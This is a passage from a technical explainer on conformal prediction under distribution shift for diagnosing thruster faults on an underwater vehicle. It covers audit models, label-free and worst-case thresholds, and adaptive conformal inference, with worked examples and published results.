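2. In the first half, record whether the old classifier's top label is right. Train an audit model to estimate r(x), the probability that it is right for input x.
3. Give the top label the probability r(x), and divide 1 − r(x) among the other labels.
4. Score the second half with the adaptive score, using the new probabilities, and set an ordinary conformal threshold.

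Engineers can divide the remaining probability among the other labels in proportion to their old softmax values, according to how often labels were confused in the past, or with another trained model. In the table of five faults, the softmax values were 0.46, 0.31, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.03. If the audit model gives the top label a 30% chance of being right and the others share the rest in proportion, the values become 0.30, 0.40, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04, and complete loss of thruster 4 becomes the most likely fault.

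The second algorithm keeps the old scores and varies the threshold. In its simplest form, engineers choose one cut-off, such as r(x) = 0.7, and calibrate the readings above and below it separately. With several cut-offs t_1, …, t_m, the threshold is

q(x) = β_0 + Σ_j β_j · 1[r(x) ≤ t_j],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. For each candidate label, the software fits the β values by quantile regression to the second-half scores plus the candidate's own score. The label enters the set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. This gives the target coverage on each side of every cut-off.

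That guarantee refers to groups defined by the audit model's estimates. Zhou and colleagues also prove a result for the groups that a perfect audit model would create. If π is the share of readings in such a group, and δ is the probability that the real audit model puts a reading on the wrong side of the cut-off, then

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) · δ/π.

A miss in the true group either also belongs to the estimated group, where at most a share α of readings are misses, or comes from a reading that the audit model put in the wrong group. Adding the two cases limits the misses in the true group, which gives a lower bound on coverage. With a 90% target, suppose the old classifier is unreliable on 10% of readings and the audit model misplaces 2% of all readings. The lower bound is 68% for the unreliable group and about 88% for the rest. A few audit errors can lower the bound substantially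 when the unreliable group is small.

In the main simulation, Zhou and colleagues trained a five-label classifier on 10,000 old cases. In the new data, 10% of cases had completely random labels, which no classifier could predict. These are the "hard" cases in the table, which shows results for 200 and 2,000 labelled new cases.

| Method | Average set size, 200 cases | Coverage of hard cases, 200 | Average set size, 2,000 cases | Coverage of hard cases, 2,000 |
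|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, new threshold | 1.24 | 45% | 1.21 | 47% |
| Retrained classifier | 3.78 | 81% | 2.26 | 70% |
| Audit, changed probabilities | 1.91 | 67% | 1.75 | 87% |
| Audit, one cut-off | 1.54 | 56% | 1.90 | 92% |
| Audit, five cut-offs | 2.22 | 74% | 1.91 | 93% |

Overall coverage was between 89% and 92% for every method, including the ordinary new threshold, so the audit helps by changing where the misses occur. With 2,000 cases, the version with five cut-offs gave hard cases an average of 4.5 of the five labels and other cases 1.3. Randomly chosen labels would also need an average of 4.5 to reach 90% coverage. Retraining did better on hard cases when there were only 200 labels, but its sets were so large that they ruled out few labels. Zhou and colleagues report the same general pattern on tumour images from two hospitals and on photographs with reduced contrast.

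Their tests only partly resemble a thruster monitor's first mission. In the main experiments, 90% of the new data came from the old conditions, whereas at sea a current or a fouled hull may affect every reading. The audit also groups readings by how reliable the classifier is, not by fault, so a rare fault could still have poor coverage within its group. At the 2.4% fault rate used earlier, two hundred labelled readings from ordinary missions would contain about five faults, and the random split would leave only two or three to train the audit model. Injecting more faults at the site would help the model learn, but the labelled set would then have a different mix of faults from the mission, and the coverage guarantee would no longer apply to the mission.

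## Adjusting the threshold without labels

Confirmed faults are scarce at sea, but a vehicle that takes one reading per second collects 3,600 unlabelled readings an hour. Several methods use such readings to reset the threshold, and others raise it in advance by an assumed margin. All of them assume something about how deployment conditions differ from calibration conditions.

### Two causes of the same readings

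In the earlier thrust example, a steady current made a 10% shortfall in thrust appear in 40% of all readings. Wear on every thruster would have the same effect without the current.

| | Steady current | Worn thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with a shortfall | 40% | 40% |
| True condition | Half healthy, half partial loss | All partial loss |
| Coverage of the tank threshold | 80% | 100% |
| Smallest average set with 90% coverage of each condition present | 1.8 labels | 0.9 labels |

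In the water current, shortfalls are as common among healthy readings as among all readings. A method that covers 90% of the healthy readings must therefore include "no fault" in 90% of all its sets. With worn thrusters, the method would receive the same readings and include "no fault" just as often, although that label would always be wrong.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If nothing links the calibration and deployment data, two deployment distributions can produce identical unlabelled readings but require different thresholds. Any label-free method that covers every class under both must return larger sets than necessary under one of them. Collecting more unlabelled readings or randomizing the sets does not avoid this.

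An engineer could rule out wear if the shortfall appeared within ten minutes, because six thrusters don't wear out that fast. This is an assumption about the shift, and the impossibility result doesn't apply under a strong enough assumption. Covariate shift and label shift are other such assumptions. Without one, the engineer needs labels, and Han and colleagues' procedure requires at least 60 labels per class to set finite thresholds for 13 classes with 95% confidence.

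### The classifier's own answers as labels

Pseudo-calibration replaces the missing labels with the classifier's own answers. Siahkali and colleagues analyse a simple version:

1. Collect n unlabelled readings in the new conditions.
2. Take the classifier's top label for each reading as its pseudo-label.
3. Score each pseudo-label as the highest logit among the other labels minus its own logit.
4. Set the threshold from these scores with the ordinary conformal rule.

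The top label always has the lowest score, so a wrong pseudo-label scores lower than the true label would have. With this score function, the top label always scores below zero and every other label scores above zero. A finite threshold set from pseudo-labels is therefore negative. Each prediction set then contains only the top label or is empty, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

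Confident mistakes reduce coverage the most. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of readings at sea, and its top softmax value on those readings is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. On the other 30% it is wrong but gives its answer a softmax value of at least 0.95. If the score is one minus the softmax value, the wrong answers all score 0.05 or less, which lowers the 90% threshold to 0.34. The true faults in those readings score at least 0.95, so the prediction sets miss all of them, and coverage is 60%. If the wrong answers had softmax values between 0.4 and 0.5, the threshold would be 0.57 and coverage would be at least 70%, with the same accuracy.

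Siahkali and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage under two main assumptions. The label frequencies must stay the same, and the shift must move the inputs of each class by no more than a fixed distance. The limit is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − R − L · W.

R is the classifier's average ramp loss on labelled data from the old conditions. This loss depends on the margin, which is the true label's logit minus the highest other logit. It is 0 for a margin of 1 or more, 1 for a margin of 0 or less, and one minus the margin in between. L is the most the margin can change per unit of input movement. W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs of each class, averaged over classes. For each class, this is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to match the new ones.

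A prediction set can miss the true label only if it omits the pseudo-label or the pseudo-label is wrong. The set omits the pseudo-label at most a fraction α of the time. The pseudo-label's error rate is at most the average ramp loss in the new conditions, which exceeds the average under calibration conditions, R, by at most L · W. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − R − L · W, which is 77% when α = 0.1, R = 0.08 and L · W = 0.05.

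The lower limit on coverage can be very conservative, because it counts every wrong pseudo-label as a miss in addition to the share α and penalizes correct answers with small margins. On mildly altered CIFAR-100 images with an 80% coverage target, the ramp loss was 63%, which gives a lower limit of 17%, while actual coverage was 42%.

Assuming that label frequencies stay the same is also a problem for thrusters. If half the tank readings are faulty but only 2.4% of sea readings are, an extra term for the changed frequencies lowers the limit by 48 percentage points. Engineers could avoid most of this drop by resampling the tank data to match the mix of faults they expect at sea.

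### Slack and random labels

Adding a fixed slack τ to the threshold can compensate for low pseudo-scores. Coverage then falls below 1 − α by at most H/(1 + τ/2), where H is the average hinge loss in the new conditions. Hinge loss is one minus the margin, or zero if that difference is negative, so it keeps growing as mistakes become more confident. With H = 0.3 and τ = 4, coverage falls at most 10 percentage points below 1 − α. But measuring H requires labels from the new conditions, and Siahkali and colleagues used such labels to choose τ in their experiment, which they present only as an illustration.

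Their main method, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, doesn't need those labels. It uses the classifier's predictive entropy,

h(x) = −Σ p(y | x) · log p(y | x),

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has the same probability. If a reading's entropy exceeds a cut-off u, the method replaces its pseudo-label with a label drawn at random from the full list. Random labels usually score higher than the top label, so they raise the threshold. To choose u, engineers repeat the procedure on labelled data from the old conditions and keep the largest cut-off that still gives the target coverage there.

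Coverage with this method is never lower than with plain pseudo-calibration, but it may still miss the target. The table extends the earlier tests on altered images, which had an 80% target, to these methods and to CIFAR-100. It gives coverage, with the average set size in brackets. Entropy scaling is explained below.

| Images and shift | Old threshold | Plain pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | Entropy scaling | New labels |
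|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72% (0.7) | 78% (0.8) | 90% (1.0) | 99% (2.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, severe | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 62% (3.1) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 77% (1.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 39% (1.2) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 95% (17.3) | 80% (5.8) |
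| CIFAR-100, severe | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 84% (20.5) | 80% (17.1) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than the old threshold on both CIFAR datasets, so using them could make a monitor less safe than leaving the threshold unchanged. Source tuning did much better, but it overshot the target coverage on mild shifts and fell 27 points short on severely altered MNIST digits. It raises the threshold only when the classifier is uncertain, so it also fails when the classifier is confident but wrong.

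The overshoot grows with the number of possible labels. On corrupted ImageNet photographs with a 90% target, source-tuned sets covered 99% of cases but contained an average of 508 of the 1,000 possible labels, compared with 145 when the threshold was set on newly labelled data. A label drawn at random from a thousand nearly always fits very badly, which pushes the threshold too high. The effect should be smaller with 13 thruster labels.

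None of these adjustments can make a set more informative at a given coverage. Siahkali and colleagues point out that two methods with the same score and threshold produce identical sets, however the threshold was chosen. In their comparison at exactly 80% coverage, source-tuned sets and sets calibrated on new labels had almost the same average size. Unlabelled data therefore help only to choose the threshold. A cautious team would probably accept the new threshold only if it is higher than the one from the tank.

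### Scaling by entropy

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, keep the old threshold and raise every softmax value when the classifier becomes less certain. They compute the entropy of the softmax output for each unlabelled reading and take the (1 − α) quantile of these entropies, u. They then multiply each softmax value by u, or by u² in a stronger version, before comparing it with the threshold. If u is below 1, they use 1 instead, so the prediction sets never shrink.

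In the first example, a label needed a softmax value of at least 0.28 to enter the set. If u is 1.5 at sea, the minimum falls to 0.19, or to 0.12 with the squared version. Partial loss of thruster 3, with a softmax value of 0.14, therefore enters the set only with the squared version.

The number of labels limits the correction. With natural logarithms, entropy cannot exceed log K for K labels, which is 2.56 for 13 labels and 0.69 for two. A monitor that only distinguishes "fault" from "no fault" would therefore never get any correction, and neither would a classifier that stays confident at sea, regardless of its accuracy.

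Kasa and colleagues tested the method on several image collections with a 90% coverage target. They also tested a version that updates the network on the unlabelled images to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The table gives coverage and average set size, using squared scaling.

| Images | Old threshold | Entropy scaling | Scaling and network updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs similar to ImageNet | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
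| Animals in camera traps | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| Satellite images | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |
| Drawings and other renditions | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| Photographs selected because classifiers fail on them | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |

Siahkali and colleagues repeated the test on renditions and also measured 72% coverage. Entropy scaling seems to work well on moderate shifts but poorly on severe ones, where a correction matters most. It fails most clearly on photographs chosen to fool classifiers, where coverage was 27% after scaling. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the statistical guarantee.

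Updating the network improved coverage on renditions and made the sets smaller. On a vehicle, it adds a risk because reducing entropy makes the network more confident in its existing answers, including wrong ones. If a water current makes healthy thrusters look weak, the updates could make the network more confident in a wrong diagnosis of partial loss. The updates also change the classifier after engineers have calibrated its threshold.

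Average coverage can also hide uneven results over time. When image corruption grew gradually along a stream, the version with network updates covered 88% of images overall, but coverage was 20 percentage points off target in the worst run of 128 consecutive images. A single scaling factor for all labels also can't correct for a fault whose scores have shifted more than those of other faults. Sharma and Dutta found a similar weakness on sketches.

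### Thresholds for the worst case

Another approach is to assume a limit on the shift and choose a threshold that maintains the target coverage for every shift within that limit. If the distribution of true-label scores moves by at most ε in total variation, coverage falls by at most ε, as shown earlier. Calibrating at 1 − α + ε therefore keeps coverage at least 1 − α.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, engineers use the 95% quantile. In the example with 19 calibration scores, this raises the threshold from 0.72 to 0.94, the largest score, and the prediction set for the new reading grows from two labels to four. A finite threshold at this setting requires at least 19 cases, so 13 separate class thresholds would require at least 247 cases.

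If ε is 0.1 or more, every set must contain every label, because a tenth of the true-label scores could have moved above any finite threshold. Total variation is therefore a very strict measure. In the normal example, raising the scores by only a quarter of a standard deviation moves the distribution by 0.1 in total variation.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies worst-case thresholds to robots designed in a simulator. The method assumes a known limit on how much deployed behaviour differs from simulated behaviour. The robot-arm test also took place in a simulator, so it doesn't establish what that limit would be for real hardware.

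Other measures of distance tolerate larger shifts. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, work with a family that includes the χ² divergence. Let r be the ratio of a score's probability in deployment to its probability in calibration. The divergence D is half the average of (r − 1)² over the calibration distribution. A threshold at the β quantile of the calibration scores then has coverage in deployment of at least

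β − √(2Dβ(1 − β)).

With enough calibration data, every finite D has a finite threshold, because rare high scores can become common only if D is large. But D is infinite if deployment produces scores that never occur in calibration.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this restriction by allowing every score to rise by up to m and a share ε of scores to also take any value. The worst-case threshold is the (1 − α + ε) quantile plus m. Setting m to zero gives the total variation rule.

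The table applies these rules to the earlier normal example, in which true-label scores rise by one standard deviation and the classifier has 13 labels. Each limit is the smallest that allows this shift, except in the last row, which adds a 5% margin.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Threshold | Coverage after the shift | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.28 | 61% | 1.1 |
| Total variation of 0.38 | Infinite | 100% | 13 |
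| χ² divergence of 0.86 | 2.56 | 94% | 4.9 |
| Every score rises by at most 1 | 2.28 | 90% | 3.7 |
| The same, except that 5% of scores may move anywhere | 2.64 | 95% | 5.3 |

The χ² threshold is the 99.5% quantile, so it requires about 190 calibration cases. The best choice of limit depends on what engineers can justify. A limit on how far each score rises suits a steady change such as a current or a worn propeller, while a limit on the share of scores that may change by any amount suits occasional events such as a tangle.

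Aolaritei and colleagues tested their rule on MNIST and ImageNet images with added noise and some wrong labels. Coverage fell below the 90% target with ordinary thresholds, but met it with both the combined rule and a χ² rule. The combined rule gave smaller sets on MNIST and similar ones on ImageNet. On camera-trap photographs from new locations, the best settings gave about 7 of 182 possible labels per set. Finding those settings required labelled test images, and the researchers leave estimating the limits automatically to future work.

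### Where a limit would come from underwater

Unlabelled sea readings show how far the inputs have moved, but they can't supply the limit, because the current and the worn thrusters in the first example produce the same inputs and very different true-label scores. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes worst-case methods that use one limit for the inputs and labels together. On a vehicle, engineers could use unlabelled readings to estimate the change in inputs and correct for it by weighting, then assume a limit only for the change in P(Y | X). They would still need something other than the unlabelled readings to justify that limit.

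A team could use earlier missions to estimate how far the scores might shift, by measuring the largest gap between the tank's score distribution and the scores from each previous site, then assuming that the next site is no worse. This needs a lot of labelled data. With 20 independent scores from a site, the measured gap averages about 0.19 even if nothing has changed. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 300 scores per site.

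Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating a plausible amount of shift from the existing data, but they describe their method as heuristic. It might work for changes that partly occur in the tank, such as a different mix of speeds. If marine growth never occurred there, the data would not show its effects.

Physical limits look more promising for a thruster monitor. Engineers could take labelled tank readings, alter them to simulate the strongest expected water current or a 5% error in the motor-current sensor, and measure how much each true label's score rises. If 98% of the scores rise by 0.8 or less, they could set m = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. This needs no new labels, and measuring the scores directly avoids needing a theoretical limit on how sharply the network responds to changes in its input. Aolaritei and colleagues found such a limit too loose in practice and chose a smaller value by hand.

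The experiments with these methods used images or simulated robots, so m and ε are unknown for a real thruster. Altered readings would also omit any effect the engineers had not thought to imitate, so the engineers could easily underestimate how far the scores move at sea.

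## Updating the threshold during a mission

A worst-case margin is fixed for the whole mission, so engineers have to guess it correctly beforehand. If true labels arrive while the vehicle is working, the software can instead raise the threshold after each miss and lower it slightly after each hit. This works for shifts of any kind or size, but the labels are hard to get for a thruster monitor.

### Adaptive conformal inference

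Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the calibration scores but let the miscoverage level vary. The target α stays fixed, and a working level α_t sets the threshold for reading t. Once the true label is known, the software updates the working level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level is steady when one set in ten misses.

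The table applies this to the 19 calibration scores from the first example, with invented outcomes.

| Reading | Working level | Threshold | Outcome | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.72 | miss | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.94 | hit | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.94 | hit | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.093 | 0.94 | miss | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.94 | hit | 0.085 |

Another 15 hits would return the level to 0.100 and the threshold to 0.72. With so few scores, the threshold moves in large jumps, and the set includes every label when the level is below 0.05.

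A larger calibration set allows finer changes to the threshold. In the normal example, where true-label scores rise by one standard deviation at sea, the working level has to fall from 0.1 to 0.011 to restore 90% coverage. If each update equalled its average value, coverage would rise from 61% to about 85% after roughly 55 labelled readings. Actual updates are noisier. For example, two misses in a row at a level of 0.011 make it negative, and the next seven prediction sets contain every label.

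Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, which they ordered by time zone to imitate election night. A fixed level lost coverage when conditions changed, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows. The method still depended on a good score, because coverage swung much more widely when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

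### Why the error rate converges

The guarantee comes from bookkeeping, and the proof has three steps:

1. If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. One update changes the level by less than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
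2. Adding up all T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(Tα − number of misses).
3. Rearranging, the miss rate differs from α by |α_1 − α_{T+1}| / (γT), which is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

None of these steps involves probability, so the readings need not be exchangeable, independent or even random.

With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 91/T, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 labelled readings. It is this large mainly because it also covers miss rates below 10%. An excess of misses lowers the level, which can fall by at most α_1 + γ, so the miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 11/T.

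| Step size γ | Labels that limit excess misses to 5 points | Misses in a row, from 0.1, that make the level negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 420 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 |

Large steps give a better bound but a less stable threshold. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005.

The proof assumes that a set containing every label always includes the true fault, which is false when the fault is missing from the label list. If two thrusters fail together and the classifier has no label for this, every set misses the fault, and each labelled reading lowers the working level by 0.009 without limit. After 1,000 such readings the level is −8.9, and once the crew repairs the thrusters, the next 8,900 sets contain every label. The software should therefore leave unlisted faults out of the updates and report them separately.

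### What the average leaves out

This update rule can produce sets that reach 90% coverage in the long run but aren't useful. Suppose the true fault always scores above 0.94 at sea, where 0.94 is the highest of the 19 calibration scores. Misses lower the working level until it is below 0.05, at which point the set includes every fault. Nine hits then raise the level from 0.041 to 0.050, the threshold returns to 0.94, and the next set misses. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so coverage is exactly 90%, but nine of every ten sets list every fault and the other omits the true one.

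Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound on the gap between actual and target coverage for single readings, under a model in which conditions change at random but follow a stable long-run pattern. The bound is weak even in their ideal case. With γ = 0.01 and no shift, it allows a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 7 percentage points. If the level that gives 90% coverage moves by an average of 0.00005 per reading, it allows 10 points.

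The average can also hide poor coverage of rare faults. Keeping a separate working level for each fault, updated only when that fault is the true label, would fix this. The bound then applies to each fault, with T counting only confirmed examples of that fault. With γ = 0.01, a fault's miss rate over 100 examples can exceed the target by at most 11 percentage points, but a vehicle at sea would take years to collect 100 examples of every fault.

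### Tracking the threshold directly

A simpler rule changes the threshold itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α)

A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and a hit lowers it by ηα. With η = 0.05, a threshold of 0.72 becomes 0.765 after a miss or 0.715 after a hit. The calibration scores set only the starting value, so the threshold is no longer limited to 19 possible values.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for scores between 0 and B, the miss rate over any W consecutive readings exceeds α by at most (B + η)/(ηW). For scores of one minus a softmax value, B is 1, so η = 0.05 gives 21/W, or 5 percentage points over 420 readings. The window can begin immediately after a shift, which makes this bound more useful than an average since launch.

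The right step size still depends on how fast conditions will change, which nobody knows beforehand. El Halabi and Brandt note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) that later methods adapt the step size or combine several copies of the algorithm. If the copies use different step sizes, the software can give more weight to the copies whose thresholds have recently fitted the scores best.

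Steps can also shrink over time. Liang and colleagues report that, for independent readings from one distribution, shrinking steps eventually bring coverage to the target at each moment, not just on average. But they adapt slowly to a late shift. A step of 0.05/√t has shrunk to 0.0005 by reading 10,000. Raising the threshold from 0.72 to 0.94 while 30% of sets miss would then take about 2,200 labelled readings, compared with 22 at a constant step of 0.05.

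### What a guarantee at each moment requires

To rule out the cycle of full and useless sets, Liang and colleagues measure "training-conditional regret", the sum over all readings of the gap between 90% and the current set's coverage given all past data. In the cycle, the gap is 10 points for nine readings and 90 points for the tenth. This averages 18 points per reading, even though long-run coverage is exactly 90%.

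Liang and colleagues' algorithm keeps the threshold fixed for a round of readings, then recomputes it from that round's scores. Each round is three times as long as the last, but if the miss rate in a round differs too much from the target, the algorithm starts again with short rounds. Over T readings with N abrupt changes, the average gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)/T). With three changes in 10,000 readings, this is 2 percentage points, before constants and logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do much better in the worst case.

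This stronger guarantee requires independent readings and a true label after every prediction, which a single mission doesn't provide. The constants in the proof are also far too cautious for a mission. Even if every prediction set missed the true label, the alarm that restarts the algorithm would need a minimum of nearly 1,000 consecutive labelled readings, so a practical version would need a lower alarm limit.

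### A safety monitor for simulated cars

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used adaptive conformal inference to predict collisions for two simulated cars. One used lidar to drive round a square of hallways, and the other shared a race track with other vehicles.

At each step, the monitor does the following:

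1. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions.
2. The monitor takes the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required clearance, 0.3 metres in the hallway and 5.4 metres on the track. The result is the predicted safety margin.
3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than the current threshold, which allows for prediction error.
4. Five steps later, the true margin is known, and the monitor updates the working level with γ = 0.005.

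Lin and colleagues combined this with incremental learning. The monitor saves cases with large prediction errors and groups similar ones, and the researchers train an extra predictor for each group. During later runs, the monitor uses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent movement.

The table gives recall (the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted) and then precision (the share of alarms that were correct), both averaged over ten trials.

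| Conditions | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive threshold and new predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, as in training | 66%, 68% | 90%, 56% | – |
| Hallway, five of 21 lidar beams missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Hallway, strong lidar noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Track, one other car, as in training | 96%, 74% | 96%, 75% | – |
| Track, five other cars | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

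With noise or extra traffic, the adaptive threshold caught more violations but raised more false alarms, and the new predictors recovered some of the lost precision. With missing lidar beams, only the new predictors improved recall, and precision fell. This fits the earlier point that a better threshold cannot replace a model that no longer works.

Measured coverage stayed within the theoretical limits, but those limits are wide for short runs. Hallway runs lasted at most 200 steps, and with γ = 0.005 the bound allows a miss rate of about 20% over that length. The worst-case thresholds of Zhao and colleagues could not be used instead in these tests because the measured shift in scores was too large for a 90% target.

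The five-step wait is the main obstacle to using this design for thrusters. A car's later positions automatically show whether the prediction was right, but a thruster monitor predicts the cause of a fault, and the underwater vehicle's later motion may fit several causes equally well.

### Labels that arrive after recovery

El Halabi and Brandt study labels that arrive a fixed number of readings late. With a delay of τ readings, the update becomes

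α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

For τ = 5, the level for reading 6 depends on the outcome of reading 1, the level for reading 7 on that of reading 2, and so on. The software is in effect running five sequences in turn, each with a fifth of the labels. The ordinary bound applies to each sequence, so the limit on excess misses grows from 11/T to 11τ/T for γ = 0.01. If readings came once per second and every label arrived an hour late, limiting excess misses to 5 percentage points would take 792,000 readings, or about nine days of continuous operation.

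Whether late labels are still useful depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio r = τ/L, where τ is the label delay and L is the time over which errors stay correlated. In their simplest model, the fraction of correlation left after the delay is e^(−r). If waves disturb the readings with an L of 10 minutes, 5% of the correlation remains when a label arrives 30 minutes late. For a tidal current with an L of five hours, 97% remains after a 10-minute delay. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well when correlation decayed gradually like this, but less well when conditions switched abruptly between states.

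Other recent methods also handle delays, provided there is a known maximum:

- *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps a single working level and updates it whenever a label arrives. Labels may be up to D rounds late, and the constants in the guarantee grow by a factor of D. The paper's experiments use only a one-round delay.
- *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers software that requests labels for selected readings, and runs n interleaved copies if labels can be n rounds late. Its bound on regret, the extra loss compared with a reference strategy, grows by a factor of n^(1/3), which is ten for a delay of 1,000.

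If the crew can identify the fault only after recovery, these methods can't change the threshold during that mission, but they can still improve it for the next one. A team could make one update per mission, using a reading chosen at random from that mission. With γ = 0.01, it would need 220 missions to keep the miss rate no more than 5 percentage points above its target. With γ = 0.1 it would need only 40, but one miss would lower the working level from 0.1 to 0.01, which requires at least 99 calibration cases for a finite threshold. Recomputing the threshold from the most recent missions seems simpler and probably better when missions are few.

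### Labels for a random share of readings

Missing labels do little harm if they are missing at random. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes an update rule for labels that appear independently, each with a known probability p_t. When a label appears, the software divides the step size by p_t; otherwise it leaves the threshold unchanged. If one reading in 100 gets a label and the basic step is 0.0005, each labelled reading has a step of 0.05. The change is the same on average as if every label had arrived, so the long-run coverage guarantee holds in expectation. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes a method that also allows for missing labels and lets engineers include prior knowledge while keeping long-run coverage.

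These guarantees don't apply if the chance of getting a label depends on the fault in a way the software doesn't know. A complete loss of thrust is easier to notice than a mild loss, so a list of reported faults contains a larger share of severe cases than actually occurs.

### When the crew checks only alarms

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever its prediction set omits "no fault", and the crew inspects the thrusters only after an alarm. The table shows 1,000 invented cases, 900 of them healthy.

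| True condition and prediction set | Alarm, so the crew checks | No alarm, so nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, set contains "no fault" | 0 | 895 |
| Healthy, set omits "no fault" | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty, set contains the true fault | 63 | 5 |
| Faulty, set omits the true fault | 2 | 30 |

The crew checks 70 cases and finds seven misses, exactly 10%, so nothing prompts a change to the working level. Yet the sets contain the true fault in only 68 of the 100 faulty cases. The software receives no feedback on 30 of the 32 missed faults because it raised no alarm in those cases.

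A separate working level for faults would make this worse. The sets missed only two (3%) of the 65 faults that the crew confirmed. That is below the 10% target, so the updates would lower the fault thresholds and the monitor would miss even more faults.

The crew can correct for this by checking a random sample of quiet cases and weighting each one by the inverse of its probability of being checked. If they inspect every alarm and 5% of the other cases, each quiet case they inspect counts as 20. They then find an average of 1.5 of the 30 hidden misses, which count as 30. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because each miss found this way changes the working level 20 times as much as an ordinary miss. The updates therefore need small steps, which make the correction slow.

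Checking the faults in each prediction set gives more information. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) assumes that feedback always shows whether the set contained the true label, but identifies the label only if it did. A crew that tested each thruster named in the set would get this feedback, provided it also ran tests when the set contained only "no fault". The method allows data chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't require exchangeability.

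Reports can also be wrong, a problem that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies. The effect on the true miss rate depends on the direction of the errors. If inspections record half of all misses as hits, the threshold settles where the recorded miss rate is 10% and the true rate is 20%. If they instead record 5% of misses as hits and 5% of hits as misses, the true miss rate settles at 5.6%, which is safe, but the sets are larger than necessary.

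### Labels from a test manoeuvre

A vehicle can create its own labels by stopping and pulsing each thruster in turn. Running these tests at random times avoids the bias from checking only alarms. With γ = 0.01, limiting excess misses to 5 points would take 220 labels, or about 37 hours at one test every ten minutes. With γ = 0.05, it would take 10 hours. Most of these labels would be "no fault", so they would help update a separate "no fault" threshold, which currents and marine growth are likely to make outdated, but would provide little information about the fault thresholds.

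The software should use the test's label to score the last reading before the test, and discard readings taken during the test. Suppose the true label's scores during tests still follow the standard normal distribution from the tank, but are one standard deviation higher in ordinary travel. Updating on the test readings would keep the threshold at 1.28, giving 90% coverage during tests and 61% the rest of the time. Using the earlier reading avoids this, as long as the fault was already present and the test didn't change it. Reversing a propeller might shake off weed, for example, and the test would then wrongly label the earlier reading "no fault".

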